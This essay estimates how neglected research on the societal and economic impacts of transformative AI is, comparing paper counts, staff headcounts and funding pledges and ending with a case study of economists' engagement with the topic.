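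Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave the best reply. He regards a problem as a cluster of solutions, and thinks how wide the cluster should be depends on the decision. Someone planning a twenty-year career needs a wide cluster, because the best solution will probably change in that time. A funder with a one-year grant can use a much narrower one. In impacts research, a student might ask whether the whole field is neglected, while the funder might ask who else is studying taxes that would still raise money if wages collapsed.

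Choosing a good problem can still matter more than choosing a good solution. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman cites estimates that giving a dollar in cash to very poor people does roughly 100 times as much good as a dollar of consumption in a rich country, and that spending it on malaria nets does over 1,000 times as much. On these figures, most of the advantage of nets comes from choosing to help the global poor. This is one example from aid, and research may differ, but it is a reason to keep comparing broad fields before looking for gaps inside them.

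### Counting indirect effort

Labour economists have spent decades studying workers who lost their jobs when a factory closed. Few of them had AI in mind, but their work is relevant to planning for mass automation. An assessor can leave such work out of the count and lower the tractability score, as 80,000 Hours does, or include it at a reduced weight.

Suppose a field has 100 papers of its own, and 5,000 papers on factory closures are each worth a fiftieth of a direct paper. Together they add the equivalent of 100 papers, which doubles the size of the field and lowers its neglectedness score by 0.6 points. If each were worth a fifth of a direct paper, they would add the equivalent of 1,000 papers and lower the score by about 2.1 points. An assessor who includes indirect work this way shouldn't also lower tractability for it, because that would count the same work twice.

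Nobody knows how much to discount papers that are only partly about a field, so most counts include only papers whose main subject is that field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, follows this rule for AI safety, so it excludes an otherwise unrelated article that ends with a short impact assessment. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) to judge how central safety was to each candidate paper. Dropping the papers where safety was only a side note removed 990 of the 3,172 candidates, almost a third.

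### How much AI research is about safety

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which has the widest coverage, reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Annual AI safety output more than quadrupled in that time, but AI research as a whole also grew. The figures cover articles with English titles and abstracts and leave out work published only in Chinese.

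ETO's staff first sorted a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote rules, many based on keywords, to imitate those judgements, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier makes some mistakes, so ETO treats the totals as estimates.

ETO's *Research Almanac*, the public database behind these figures, now covers safety articles from 2019 to 2024. ETO counts 11,829 with at least one author at an American organisation. That is 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66 percent over the period and Chinese output by 365 percent. The 2 percent share is for the earlier period. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts applications of AI to medicine at roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research.

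Much of the leading work in machine learning appears at conferences, where the share of papers on AI safety has grown very quickly. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at three of the largest conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, using their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 1.5 percent in 2023, 6.1 percent in 2025 and 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS takes place later in the year.

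Silva and Oduro found nearly the same growth in 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety rose from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 percent) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), while AI ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent. This confirmation is weaker than it looks because the two studies share many papers, use similar definitions, and both classified papers with DeepSeek models.

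In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, then asked a language model which were really about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

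The share of papers on safety is higher among large companies' and universities' papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 such papers from five AI companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them (12.5 percent) as safety and reliability research. When they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, the share was about 12 percent at the universities and 16 percent at the companies.

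*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 posts by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, all published on the companies' own websites. A language model sorted them into safety, capabilities and other work. The safety share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind. These trends are weak evidence about how each company divides its researchers' time, because the model was given only titles and the units aren't comparable. A company may put every paper in an index but only selected results on its blog. Anthropic's decline could also simply mean that its product teams have started to publish more posts.

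### Why the shares differ

| Papers searched | Years | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language AI articles, ETO | 2018–2023 | Very broad, including bias and explainability | About 2% |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | Misalignment and misuse of highly capable systems | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Ten conferences, Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | Misalignment and misuse of highly capable systems | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
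| Twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Broad, including robustness and explainability | 2.8%, or 3.4% with mixed papers |
| Generative AI papers from eleven institutions, Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including ethics, privacy and policy | 12.5% |

Safety research has grown fast, but comparing ETO's 2 percent with the 8.3 percent for 2026 doesn't measure by how much, because ETO defines safety more broadly. At the three large conferences, safety made up only 215 of 22,661 papers from 2019 to 2023, or just under 1 percent. ETO's share, which covers 2018 to 2023, is about twice as high, as one would expect from its broader definition.

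Strauss and colleagues report the highest share partly because they searched the narrowest set of papers. Their total leaves out image recognition, robotics and most other AI research that doesn't involve generative models. They also count ethics and privacy as part of safety.

The effect of the definition is clearest where two teams sorted the same papers. Roytburg and Miller counted 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and Silva and Oduro counted 6,408, but the two teams classified many papers differently. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and their own method put only 27 percent in that class, with 31 percent under reliability, 32 percent under general machine learning and 10 percent under ethics. Some of these papers make narrow systems, such as image recognition software, more robust. Others use words like "safe" or "conservative"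 in a technical sense that has little to do with danger from AI. The two methods agreed more often on ethics papers, 81 percent of the time.

Errors by the model that sorts the papers seem to matter less. Silva and Oduro repeated part of their work with a language model from another company, and the two models agreed for 98 percent of papers on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research. They agreed for 85 percent on whether safety or ethics was central to the paper. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 on that second question, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

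Shares of any kind show what a research community pays attention to, but they are only loosely related to neglectedness, which depends on the absolute amount of work. ETO's 45,000 articles are a lot of work even if they are 2 percent of the total. If half of all other AI researchers retired, safety's share would nearly double without anyone having done more safety research.

### What these counts include about societal impacts

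ETO's definition covers only harms that result directly from an AI system's actions. As an example of an article it would exclude, ETO gives one on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain types of governments, which is a central question of impacts research. ETO also normally leaves out research agendas, such as the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and is less likely to count work on public policy. Its count of 56,000 articles is therefore almost useless for estimating the size of impacts research.

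Silva and Oduro divide their papers into finer categories, and five of these are close to research on the societal impacts of transformative AI. Among safety papers, they found 21 on policy and governance and 6 on strategy and forecasting. Among ethics papers, they found 33 on environmental and societal impact, 58 on labour and data work, and 140 on regulation and standards. Together, the five categories contain 258 papers, or 0.37 percent of the total.

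Most of the 258 papers probably don't qualify as impacts research. The ethics papers usually concern rules for systems that people already use or could use today, not rules for an economy that AI has transformed. Counting only policy, governance, strategy and forecasting leaves 27 papers, about 4 in every 10,000. If an assessor measured the size of the field by its papers, using 27 instead of 258 would change the neglectedness score by almost two points.

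At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the corresponding safety categories contain 26 papers on policy and governance and 8 on strategy and forecasting, out of 55,794. The main AI conferences therefore publish very little on societal impacts, even though safety papers have multiplied. These counts leave out work published elsewhere, so they don't measure how many people study these subjects. An economist with a model of wages after full automation would normally send it to an economics journal, and a lawyer would send an article on AI and constitutional government to a law review.

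Companies seem to follow the same pattern. Strauss and colleagues sorted safety research into eight categories and found that the five companies had consistently given low priority to policy and governance, and to the risks of products already in use, including their effects on society. None of the eight categories is about economic effects as such. The first step could also have excluded a paper on AI and wages, because it kept only papers with words such as "safety", "risk" or "governance" in the title or abstract. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* has no category for societal impacts, so a company's study of employment would most likely be counted under "other".

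*A genealogy of AI safety* covers a longer period and counts events in the field's history instead of papers. The share of events in "foundations and strategy" fell from 67 percent in 2005 to 2013 to 6 percent in 2024 to 2026, as technical work grew. Part of this category resembles macrostrategy, but it also includes theoretical work on AI itself. Since the whole field grew enormously, the smaller share doesn't show that people do less strategic work now.

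### Which researchers get counted

An assessor might search for impacts research among papers by social scientists, or in the places where AI researchers publish. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, give reasons to be careful with both methods. They examined about 102,000 papers from 2014 to 2024 in four sections of arXiv, a public repository that AI researchers use heavily. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications and trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical and social concerns.

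Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, devoted 20.9 percent of their sentences to societal concerns, compared with 7.8 percent for teams of only computer scientists. But computer scientists write most of the papers, and their teams' share of all sentences on these concerns rose from 49.0 percent in 2014 to 71.2 percent in 2024. The share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7 percent to 3.8 percent over the same period.

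This doesn't mean that social scientists have lost interest in AI. Markus and colleagues deliberately left out the journals of other disciplines, where many social scientists publish. Some researchers who apply computing to social questions may also count as computer scientists because of their earlier papers. "Societal" here is broad enough to include medical imaging and translation, so most of this work isn't impacts research.

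Searching only for authors in social science departments would miss the computer scientists who now write most of the societal material on arXiv, while searching only arXiv would miss economists, lawyers and political scientists who publish elsewhere. It is safer to define the field by its questions, search several disciplines, and record the authors' backgrounds afterwards.

Starting from a list of well-known organisations has a similar weakness. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had a known connection to a dedicated safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available had one. Even if the search for these connections missed a tenth of them, a count based on such a list would have found less than a fifth of the 2026 papers.

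Following co-authors from one paper to the next doesn't solve the problem. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that about 5 percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of the links between the two groups. A search that started with safety researchers could therefore easily miss most of the ethics community. Economists and lawyers might be even harder to find this way, because many never publish at an AI conference.

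A count of impacts research therefore has to include economics working papers, law and political science journals, and reports by companies and research institutes. The conference counts would miss Anthropic's economic scenarios and the open letter *We Must Act Now*, for example. Reports also vary more than papers do, from a few pages of opinion to a year's work by a team, so the number of people who work on them and the money they cost are better measures of effort than the number of reports.

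## Counting the people and the money

A headcount can include work that never appears as a paper. To make one, an assessor lists the organisations in a field, estimates how many people at each work on the subject, converts part-time work into full-time equivalents (FTEs), and corrects for people the list missed.

To correct for missing organisations, two people can draw up lists independently. Suppose one finds 60 organisations, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's organisations, so they probably found about half of all organisations, which means the total is about 100. The two lists contain only 80 different organisations, so about 20 are still missing. If both people started from the same well-known names, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

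### AI safety and governance staff

The most detailed headcount covers AI safety and governance, so it is only a proxy for impacts research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 FTEs work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

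Readers objected that McAleese had missed dozens of organisations, including many in China, as well as people at universities who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. He agreed that he had counted only the staff of AI safety organisations. The conference papers discussed earlier support the objection, since most safety papers in 2026 had no known connection to a dedicated safety organisation.

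Some estimates for individual organisations were also wrong. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10, and another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, not 30. Other errors made the total too high. McAleese had entered Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, and later replaced both with a single entry of 30. He gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 non-technical FTEs, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to transformative AI.

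Part of the growth since 2022 comes from better searching. McAleese's earlier post put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and his 2025 post puts it above 100. Some of this upward revision comes from a change in method, because the 2025 post assumes that every organisation has always had its present size. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from its founding in 2010. This makes the revision a poor guide to how many people are missing from the count today. One reader nevertheless inferred from such revisions that the 2025 figure is probably also too low and that the true number is 50 to 100 percent higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

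Google Scholar labels also suggest that governance research has grown. In 2022, McAleese found 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance", and by 2025 there were more than 300. Researchers choose their own labels, and some may have relabelled work they were already doing, but the increase doesn't depend on his list of organisations.

The closest thing to a 2026 update covers only AI companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) reportedly counted about 373 people working on safety at four companies, around 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese had counted 25 FTEs at OpenAI, 15 in technical work and 10 in governance. OpenAI may have hired more safety staff in the meantime, but an eightfold difference within months suggests that the two counts define safety work differently. McAleese included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability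 (the study of what happens inside an AI model), and he admits that this leaves out people who do such work part-time.

### How much of the non-technical work is research

McAleese's printed table of non-technical organisations contains 45 entries and 489 FTEs, slightly fewer than the 500 in his summary. Adding up the entries by the labels he gave them produces these totals:

| Label | Organisations | FTEs |
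|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 |
| Research | 17 | 161 |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 |
| Whistleblower support and monitoring of companies | 2 | 6 |

Research and forecasting add up to 181 FTEs, or about 170 without the 15 at Open Philanthropy, which is mainly a grant-maker. The largest entry in the governance category is the European AI Office, a regulator with 50 FTEs, but the category also includes groups that do a lot of research. Four of these, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, have 75 FTEs together. Adding them to the 181 gives about 260, so between a third and a half of the non-technical work is research of some kind.

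Much of this research isn't impacts research. For example, one of the main workstreams in GovAI's 2025 annual report was on how independent reviewers could check whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. This is useful governance work, but it barely addresses wages, public budgets or who would hold power in a transformed economy. If the guess of one quarter for the Leverhulme Centre applied to all 170 to 260 researchers, about 40 to 65 FTEs would be doing impacts research. One person's guess about one institute can't support a precise figure, but it suggests that the organisations on this list employ dozens of impacts researchers, not hundreds.

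This estimate covers only part of the field. McAleese was looking for AI safety organisations, so his list leaves out economics departments, law schools and most think tanks. It also leaves out economists at AI companies. OpenAI's page for its Economic Research team, for example, lists three part-time economists in residence and three visiting doctoral students in addition to its permanent researchers.

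### Macrostrategy staff

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, one of the best-known centres for macrostrategy, closed in 2024. McAleese lists it under technical safety with 10 FTEs, so the figure doesn't show how many macrostrategy researchers it had.

Four organisations in McAleese's non-technical table plausibly work on AI macrostrategy: Forethought (8 FTEs), the Center on Long-Term Risk (5), AI Impacts (3) and the Center for the Study of Existential Risk (3). Adding Formation Research (2), which studies how AI could lock societies into a lasting bad state but appears in his technical table, brings the total to 21 FTEs. The total rises to 30 if we include the AI Futures Project (5), which publishes forecasts but has the label "advocacy", and the Transformative Futures Institute (4).

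These figures are McAleese's guesses, and some of the people may do other kinds of work. They also cover only AI, while macrostrategy includes other subjects. Still, a field with 20 to 30 FTEs would score between 9.0 and 9.4 for neglectedness on the 80,000 Hours scale, and a new centre with ten researchers would increase its workforce by a third to a half. Adding these people to the estimate of 40 to 65 impacts researchers would involve double counting, because most of them are already in the table that estimate comes from.

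### Who pays for impacts research

The largest philanthropic pledge comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. In October 2025 it promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Some of the money goes through a shared fund. Each foundation gives the rest from its own budget as "aligned" grants, which may include grants it would have made anyway.

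The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the shared fund had awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open call. The fund awarded $3 million for a public education programme in libraries and named nine organisations that would receive $500,000 each. Four of these nine grants, worth $2 million in total, have research or policy analysis among their stated purposes. The others support work such as journalism, legal advocacy and art. These totals exclude the aligned grants, so the coalition has probably spent more than $2 million on research.

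Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, pays for research more directly. It awarded over $3 million to 19 two-year studies, according to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The studies will cover people such as loan officers at East African banks and American drivers who compete with autonomous taxis. Most of these studies would still be worth doing if AI never became transformative, so they are borderline at best under the test used to define the field.

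AI companies began with small grants. In June 2025, Anthropic (2025) launched a programme that offered economists $10,000 to $50,000 each, plus $5,000 in credits for using its AI models, and asked for results within six months. A year later, the company announced $350 million in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, of which $200 million is for research. The other $150 million pays for a fellowship that places people early in their careers in communities to help spread the benefits of AI.

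Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) describes the plans for that $200 million. The company won't directly fund any project below $1 million and wants most to cost between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund would pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects. Many of the proposed subjects are clearly impacts research, such as how to support people if unemployment stops being temporary, and who would really bear the cost of a tax on AI.

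A large budget may pay for few researchers. Anthropic is interested in trials that give people a livable income for a long period, and most of the cost of such a trial is the income itself. Suppose 1,000 people receive $1,500 a month for a year while five researchers study the effects. The payments cost $18 million, which gives a neglectedness score of 7.5, while the number of researchers gives a score of 10.6. Under the 80,000 Hours rule the lower score counts, so the subject would look fairly crowded even though only five people were studying it. In such cases an assessor should record both figures.

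OpenAI and the non-profit foundation that controls it have several programmes. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, announced an initial $250 million from the foundation in May 2026. It will pay for better measurement of the economy, help for workers and communities, and new ways of sharing economic gains, but the announcement doesn't say how much is for research. The company itself has awarded much smaller sums:

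- In its Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI (2026) offers each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, for 2 to 12 months. Each project would therefore receive between $40,000 and $115,000. The first cohort has 14 projects, so the total should be between $0.6 million and $1.6 million. The researchers use data on how people use OpenAI's products and coordinate publication with the company, so most of them will be studying AI that already exists.
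- In August 2026 the company gave $1 million, and up to $1 million in credits, to 14 six-month policy projects, listed in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). About six of them look like impacts research. The Tax Foundation, for example, will examine how governments could raise revenue if AI shifted income from labour to capital. Others concern biosecurity, energy supply or software for Brazilian hospitals. If OpenAI divided the cash equally, the six projects would receive about $430,000 between them.

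| Source | Programme | Amount | Period | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Humanity AI | $500 million pledged, of which the shared fund had awarded $8 million by May 2026 | Five years | Advocacy, education, journalism, art and some research |
| Philanthropy | Schmidt Sciences | Over $3 million awarded | Two years | 19 studies of AI at work |
| AI company | Anthropic research fund | $200 million pledged | Not stated | Large trials and pilots of economic policies |
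| AI company | OpenAI research exchange | About $0.6–1.6 million (estimate) | 2–12 months | 14 studies, mostly of existing AI |
| AI company | OpenAI policy grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | Six months | 14 projects, about six on the impacts of transformative AI |
| Company's foundation | OpenAI Foundation | $250 million pledged | Not stated | Research, support for workers and new institutions |

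The table omits government spending because it is hard to separate from other public spending. A professor who spends a third of her time on the economics of transformative AI may receive her whole salary from a public university, and no budget lists a third of that salary as spending on this research. The table also omits grants from the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals, and WASP-HS, a Swedish programme of university research on AI and society.

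Money for using AI doesn't belong in the table because it isn't for research. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, which will explore how AI could help with services, the arts and local news. The foundation is also working with the Rockefeller Foundation on a $50 million programme to improve city services through AI. Some of these organisations may still learn useful things about AI's effects.

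### Errors in adding up the money

The headline figures add up to about $2.4 billion. Anthropic has announced $350 million and a research fund of $200 million. Humanity AI has announced $500 million and $18 million. In March 2026 OpenAI promised at least $1 billion through its foundation over the following year, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. The foundation has since announced $250 million and two programmes of $50 million.

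Several of these sums are included in others. Anthropic's $200 million is part of its $350 million, and Humanity AI's $18 million is part of its $500 million, so the total falls to $2.2 billion. The $250 million and the two sums of $50 million may also be part of OpenAI's $1 billion, which would reduce the total to $1.85 billion. But the $1 billion also covers life sciences and community programmes, and Anthropic's total includes its fellowship. Only three of the pledges include a substantial amount for research on AI and society. Together they come to $950 million, and some of that will go to advocacy, services or income payments.

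An assessor can also count a single grant twice, because both the funder and the recipient may report it. Humanity AI listed a $500,000 grant to Partnership on AI, a non-profit, which later announced the same grant. The error is worse with a shared fund, because the assessor might count the money when a foundation pays it in, when the fund awards it and when the recipient reports it. Adding salaries to grants also counts money twice, since grants pay many of the salaries. It is safest to count money only where someone spends it on research.

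People can also be counted twice. Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University is on the lists of both Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI's research exchange. If each grant paid for half of his time, he would count as one FTE in total, not two.

Another mistake is to treat a total for several years as annual spending. Humanity AI's $500 million is spread over five years, so it averages $100 million a year. Anthropic hasn't said how long its $200 million will last. It would be $100 million a year if spent over two years, but $20 million a year if spent over ten. This fivefold difference changes the neglectedness score by 1.4 points.

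The opposite mistake is to count only this year's payments and ignore later commitments. Suppose a field has $10 million this year and funders have promised it $60 million for next year. A student who will finish a doctorate next summer should use the second figure, which lowers the neglectedness score from 8 to 6.4. Pledged money can arrive late or go elsewhere, so an assessor might reduce the figure to account for that chance. By early October 2026, Anthropic appeared to have announced no grants from its $200 million, and the OpenAI Foundation none from its $250 million.

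### What annual spending might be

The awards in the table total between $5 million and $7 million a year. This includes half of Schmidt Sciences' two-year total, all of OpenAI's two programmes, and the $2 million that Humanity AI gave for work that includes research. Most of this money pays for research on existing AI, so the amount for research on the impacts of transformative AI is smaller.

These awards can't be all the funding, because they wouldn't pay for the people already counted. At the $150,000 a year that Pritchett assumed for an economist, the 170 to 260 researchers at non-technical organisations would cost $25 million to $39 million a year, and the 40 to 65 who may do impacts research would cost $6 million to $10 million. The second range depends on guesses about what share of the work qualifies and what a researcher costs, and it leaves out universities, governments and the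 companies' own economists.

Published figures are therefore not enough to estimate a range for the whole field's annual spending. If the pledged $950 million arrived evenly over five years, it could add as much as $190 million a year, about 30 times the low estimate of $6 million for current staff. On the 80,000 Hours scale, $6 million scores 8.4 for neglectedness and $190 million scores 5.4. Since nobody knows how much of the pledged money will pay for impacts research, an assessor comparing this field with another should try both scores and see whether the ranking changes.

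## A worked case: how much attention economists give to transformative AI

Economists talk a lot about AI, which was by far the hottest topic at the American Economic Association's January 2025 meeting, according to Planet Money's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025). But people who have looked into how much economists work on transformative AI give very different answers.

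### Fewer than a dozen economists?

In the spring of 2026, a physicist who had been reading economists' work and writing to them claimed in an online essay that probably fewer than a dozen of them took transformative AI seriously. A reader replied that economists publish little about the possibility but don't ignore it, and cited an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025), Wynne and Derr plot American output per person since 1870 and several possible paths to 2050. One path continues the past growth rate of about 1.9 percent a year. On another, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, while on a third they turn hostile and humanity dies out. Wynne and Derr see little evidence for giving either extreme much weight. They think it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points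 to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would raise output per person in 2050 by only a few thousand dollars.

The essay counts economists whose published work engages seriously with transformative AI. The reply counts anyone who has considered the possibility, including economists who then set it aside, as Wynne and Derr do. Both sides could be roughly right about what they count, but a dozen is too low even for published work. The introduction to the NBER volume names 28 authors, and two chapters have further co-authors. But the organisers had asked them all to suspend disbelief, so writing a chapter doesn't show that an author expects transformative AI to arrive.

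An assessor can measure research effort by the working time economists spend on transformative AI, without knowing what they believe about it. That time could be large even if most of them thought transformative AI unlikely.

### From a workshop to a book

Some economists had modelled extreme automation long before the recent growth in interest. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek surveyed what existing models implied for output growth, wages and labour's share of income. They concentrated on the long run and left out the transition. An earlier 2019 NBER volume dealt mainly with AI for narrow tasks but included a chapter by Korinek and Stiglitz on income distribution and unemployment.

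A more organised effort began with a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. The Stanford white paper that followed, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, set out sixteen questions in eight areas, with four on growth and three on income distribution but only one on geopolitics. The white paper treats the transition to a transformed economy as a concern in every area, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues made that transition the ninth "grand challenge" in their 2025 agenda. The Stanford conference was held the month the agenda appeared, and the University of Chicago Press dates the resulting book to 2026.

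Teaching and data collection have grown too. A Stanford course on the economics of transformative AI has at least twenty sessions, including several on existential risk and AI governance. Karen Dynan and Brynjolfsson lead an NBER project on measuring AI's economic effects, with a grant from Schmidt Sciences.

Counting publications would exaggerate this growth, because the same people write many of them. McCourt's press release, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, lists contributions to that collection from Korinek and Lockwood on public finance, Stevenson on meaning and purpose, and Agrawal and Gans on a "genius supply shock". All five also wrote for the NBER volume on much the same subjects.

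It is also unclear how far the agenda has influenced other economists. One index lists three works that cite the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues: Korinek and Lockwood's chapter, a study of American job advertisements, and a study of Belgian AI start-ups. Such indexes are incomplete and citations take time to appear, so the short list is only weak evidence that the agenda has had little influence so far.

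### What the NBER volume covers

The table below places each chapter under whichever of the nine challenges is closest to its main subject. The introduction by Agrawal and colleagues doesn't assign chapters to challenges, and several chapters could fit under more than one.

| Challenge | Chapters | What they study |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2 | The effect of cheap, genius-level intelligence; why GDP misses much of what AI produces |
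| Innovation | 2 | What slows discovery down; how algorithms change scientific methods |
| Income distribution | 3 | Which workers can adjust; wages in the long run; taxes when labour income shrinks |
| Decision-making power | 5 | Monopoly in AI markets; AI agents as traders; falling transaction costs; how firms reorganise; central planning |
| Geoeconomics | 0 | Partly covered by the chapter on monopoly |
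| Information flows | 1 | Weaker incentives to produce original information |
| Safety risks | 1 | How much to spend on reducing existential risk |
| Human well-being | 2 | Finding meaning without work; algorithms that help people make choices |
| Transition dynamics | 0 | Partly covered by the chapters on wages and taxes |

Geoeconomics and transition dynamics have no chapter of their own. On geoeconomics, Athey and Morton show how workers in a country that imports AI could lose their jobs and also pay a foreign monopolist's prices. The white paper raised many other questions, including whether autonomous weapons would make wars more likely and how countries with little technology could avoid being left behind.

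Restrepo finds that the order in which tasks are automated affects the cost of adjusting during the transition. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments first shift from taxing labour to taxing consumption, and later tax autonomous AI systems directly. Neither chapter tries to explain what would happen year by year if automation were fast.

Five chapters address decision-making power, but most are about markets and firms. Only Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter on central planning discusses at any length who would hold political power.

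A volume of invited papers reflects whom the editors asked, so a gap in it doesn't prove a gap in the discipline. Some work on safety, for example, appears elsewhere. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, describes a growing theoretical literature on how to use an AI adviser whose goals may differ from its user's. But the guide also supports the impression that some areas get little attention. It calls AI's macroeconomic effects on low-income countries "particularly neglected" and says economists rarely study how concentration in the AI industry could turn into political power. Its authors warn that they aren't experts in several of the areas they cover.

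### The July 2026 statement

On 13 July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released *We Must Act Now*. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek, who also edited the NBER volume, organised it with Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, prints the statement's three points. The first is that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as mass job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. The third is that economists, governments and the technology industry should study "the economics of transformative AI" without delay and create institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

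More than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when it was released. Two days later the number was close to 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They include economists as different in their politics as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. Many signatories aren't economists, though. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions computer scientists and executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that one of the first to sign was Roshni Raveendhran, who studies technology, human behaviour and the future of work.

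The statement is good evidence that concern about transformative AI is no longer confined to a few specialists. Even Daron Acemoglu, whom Lichtenberg describes as the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity, signed it. But the wording is cautious enough that an economist who gave transformative AI a 5 percent chance could agree that AI "may" become far more powerful and that this "could" transform the economy.

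The statement shows very little about research effort, because signing takes minutes. If the first 200 signatories spend an average of 2 percent of their working time on transformative AI, they amount to 4 full-time researchers, and if they spend 20 percent, they amount to 40. The list of names is compatible with either figure. The list also grew almost tenfold in two days, and research effort can't have grown that fast.

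An assessor could still use the list as a starting point, by checking how many of the economists on it had published on transformative AI before July 2026 and how many do so in the following two years. A large increase would suggest that the statement changed what they work on, or at least that it came when they were moving towards the topic anyway.

### The claim that the field is shallow

Joel Becker, a colleague of Cunningham's and a former economist, argues in *Economists, mobilize* that the field is "shallow", so economists new to it could quickly do work at its frontier. He says that basic questions go unanswered, that METR has far more to do than it can manage, and that economists could easily improve on much of what he and METR have done. He adds that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of AI have left academic economics, or would once have gone into it but didn't.

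His call for urgency rests on an argument by Cunningham, who thinks there is a better than 10 percent chance that AI will exceed human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Cunningham argues that this would be an unprecedented shock, so economists should respond with the urgency they would bring to a world war or to COVID. A sceptic could agree that the conclusion follows but dispute the 10 percent estimate, as Wynne and Derr presumably would.

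Becker thinks that three questions matter most:

- How soon will AI be able to speed up AI research very sharply?
- Will superintelligence follow, and how quickly?
- What should governments do, given the answers?

He writes that, by this standard, applied studies of "yesterday's AI" are "very much not first-order". He thinks questions about jobs and the spread of AI are central only to the extent that they affect the productive capacity AI companies could soon control.

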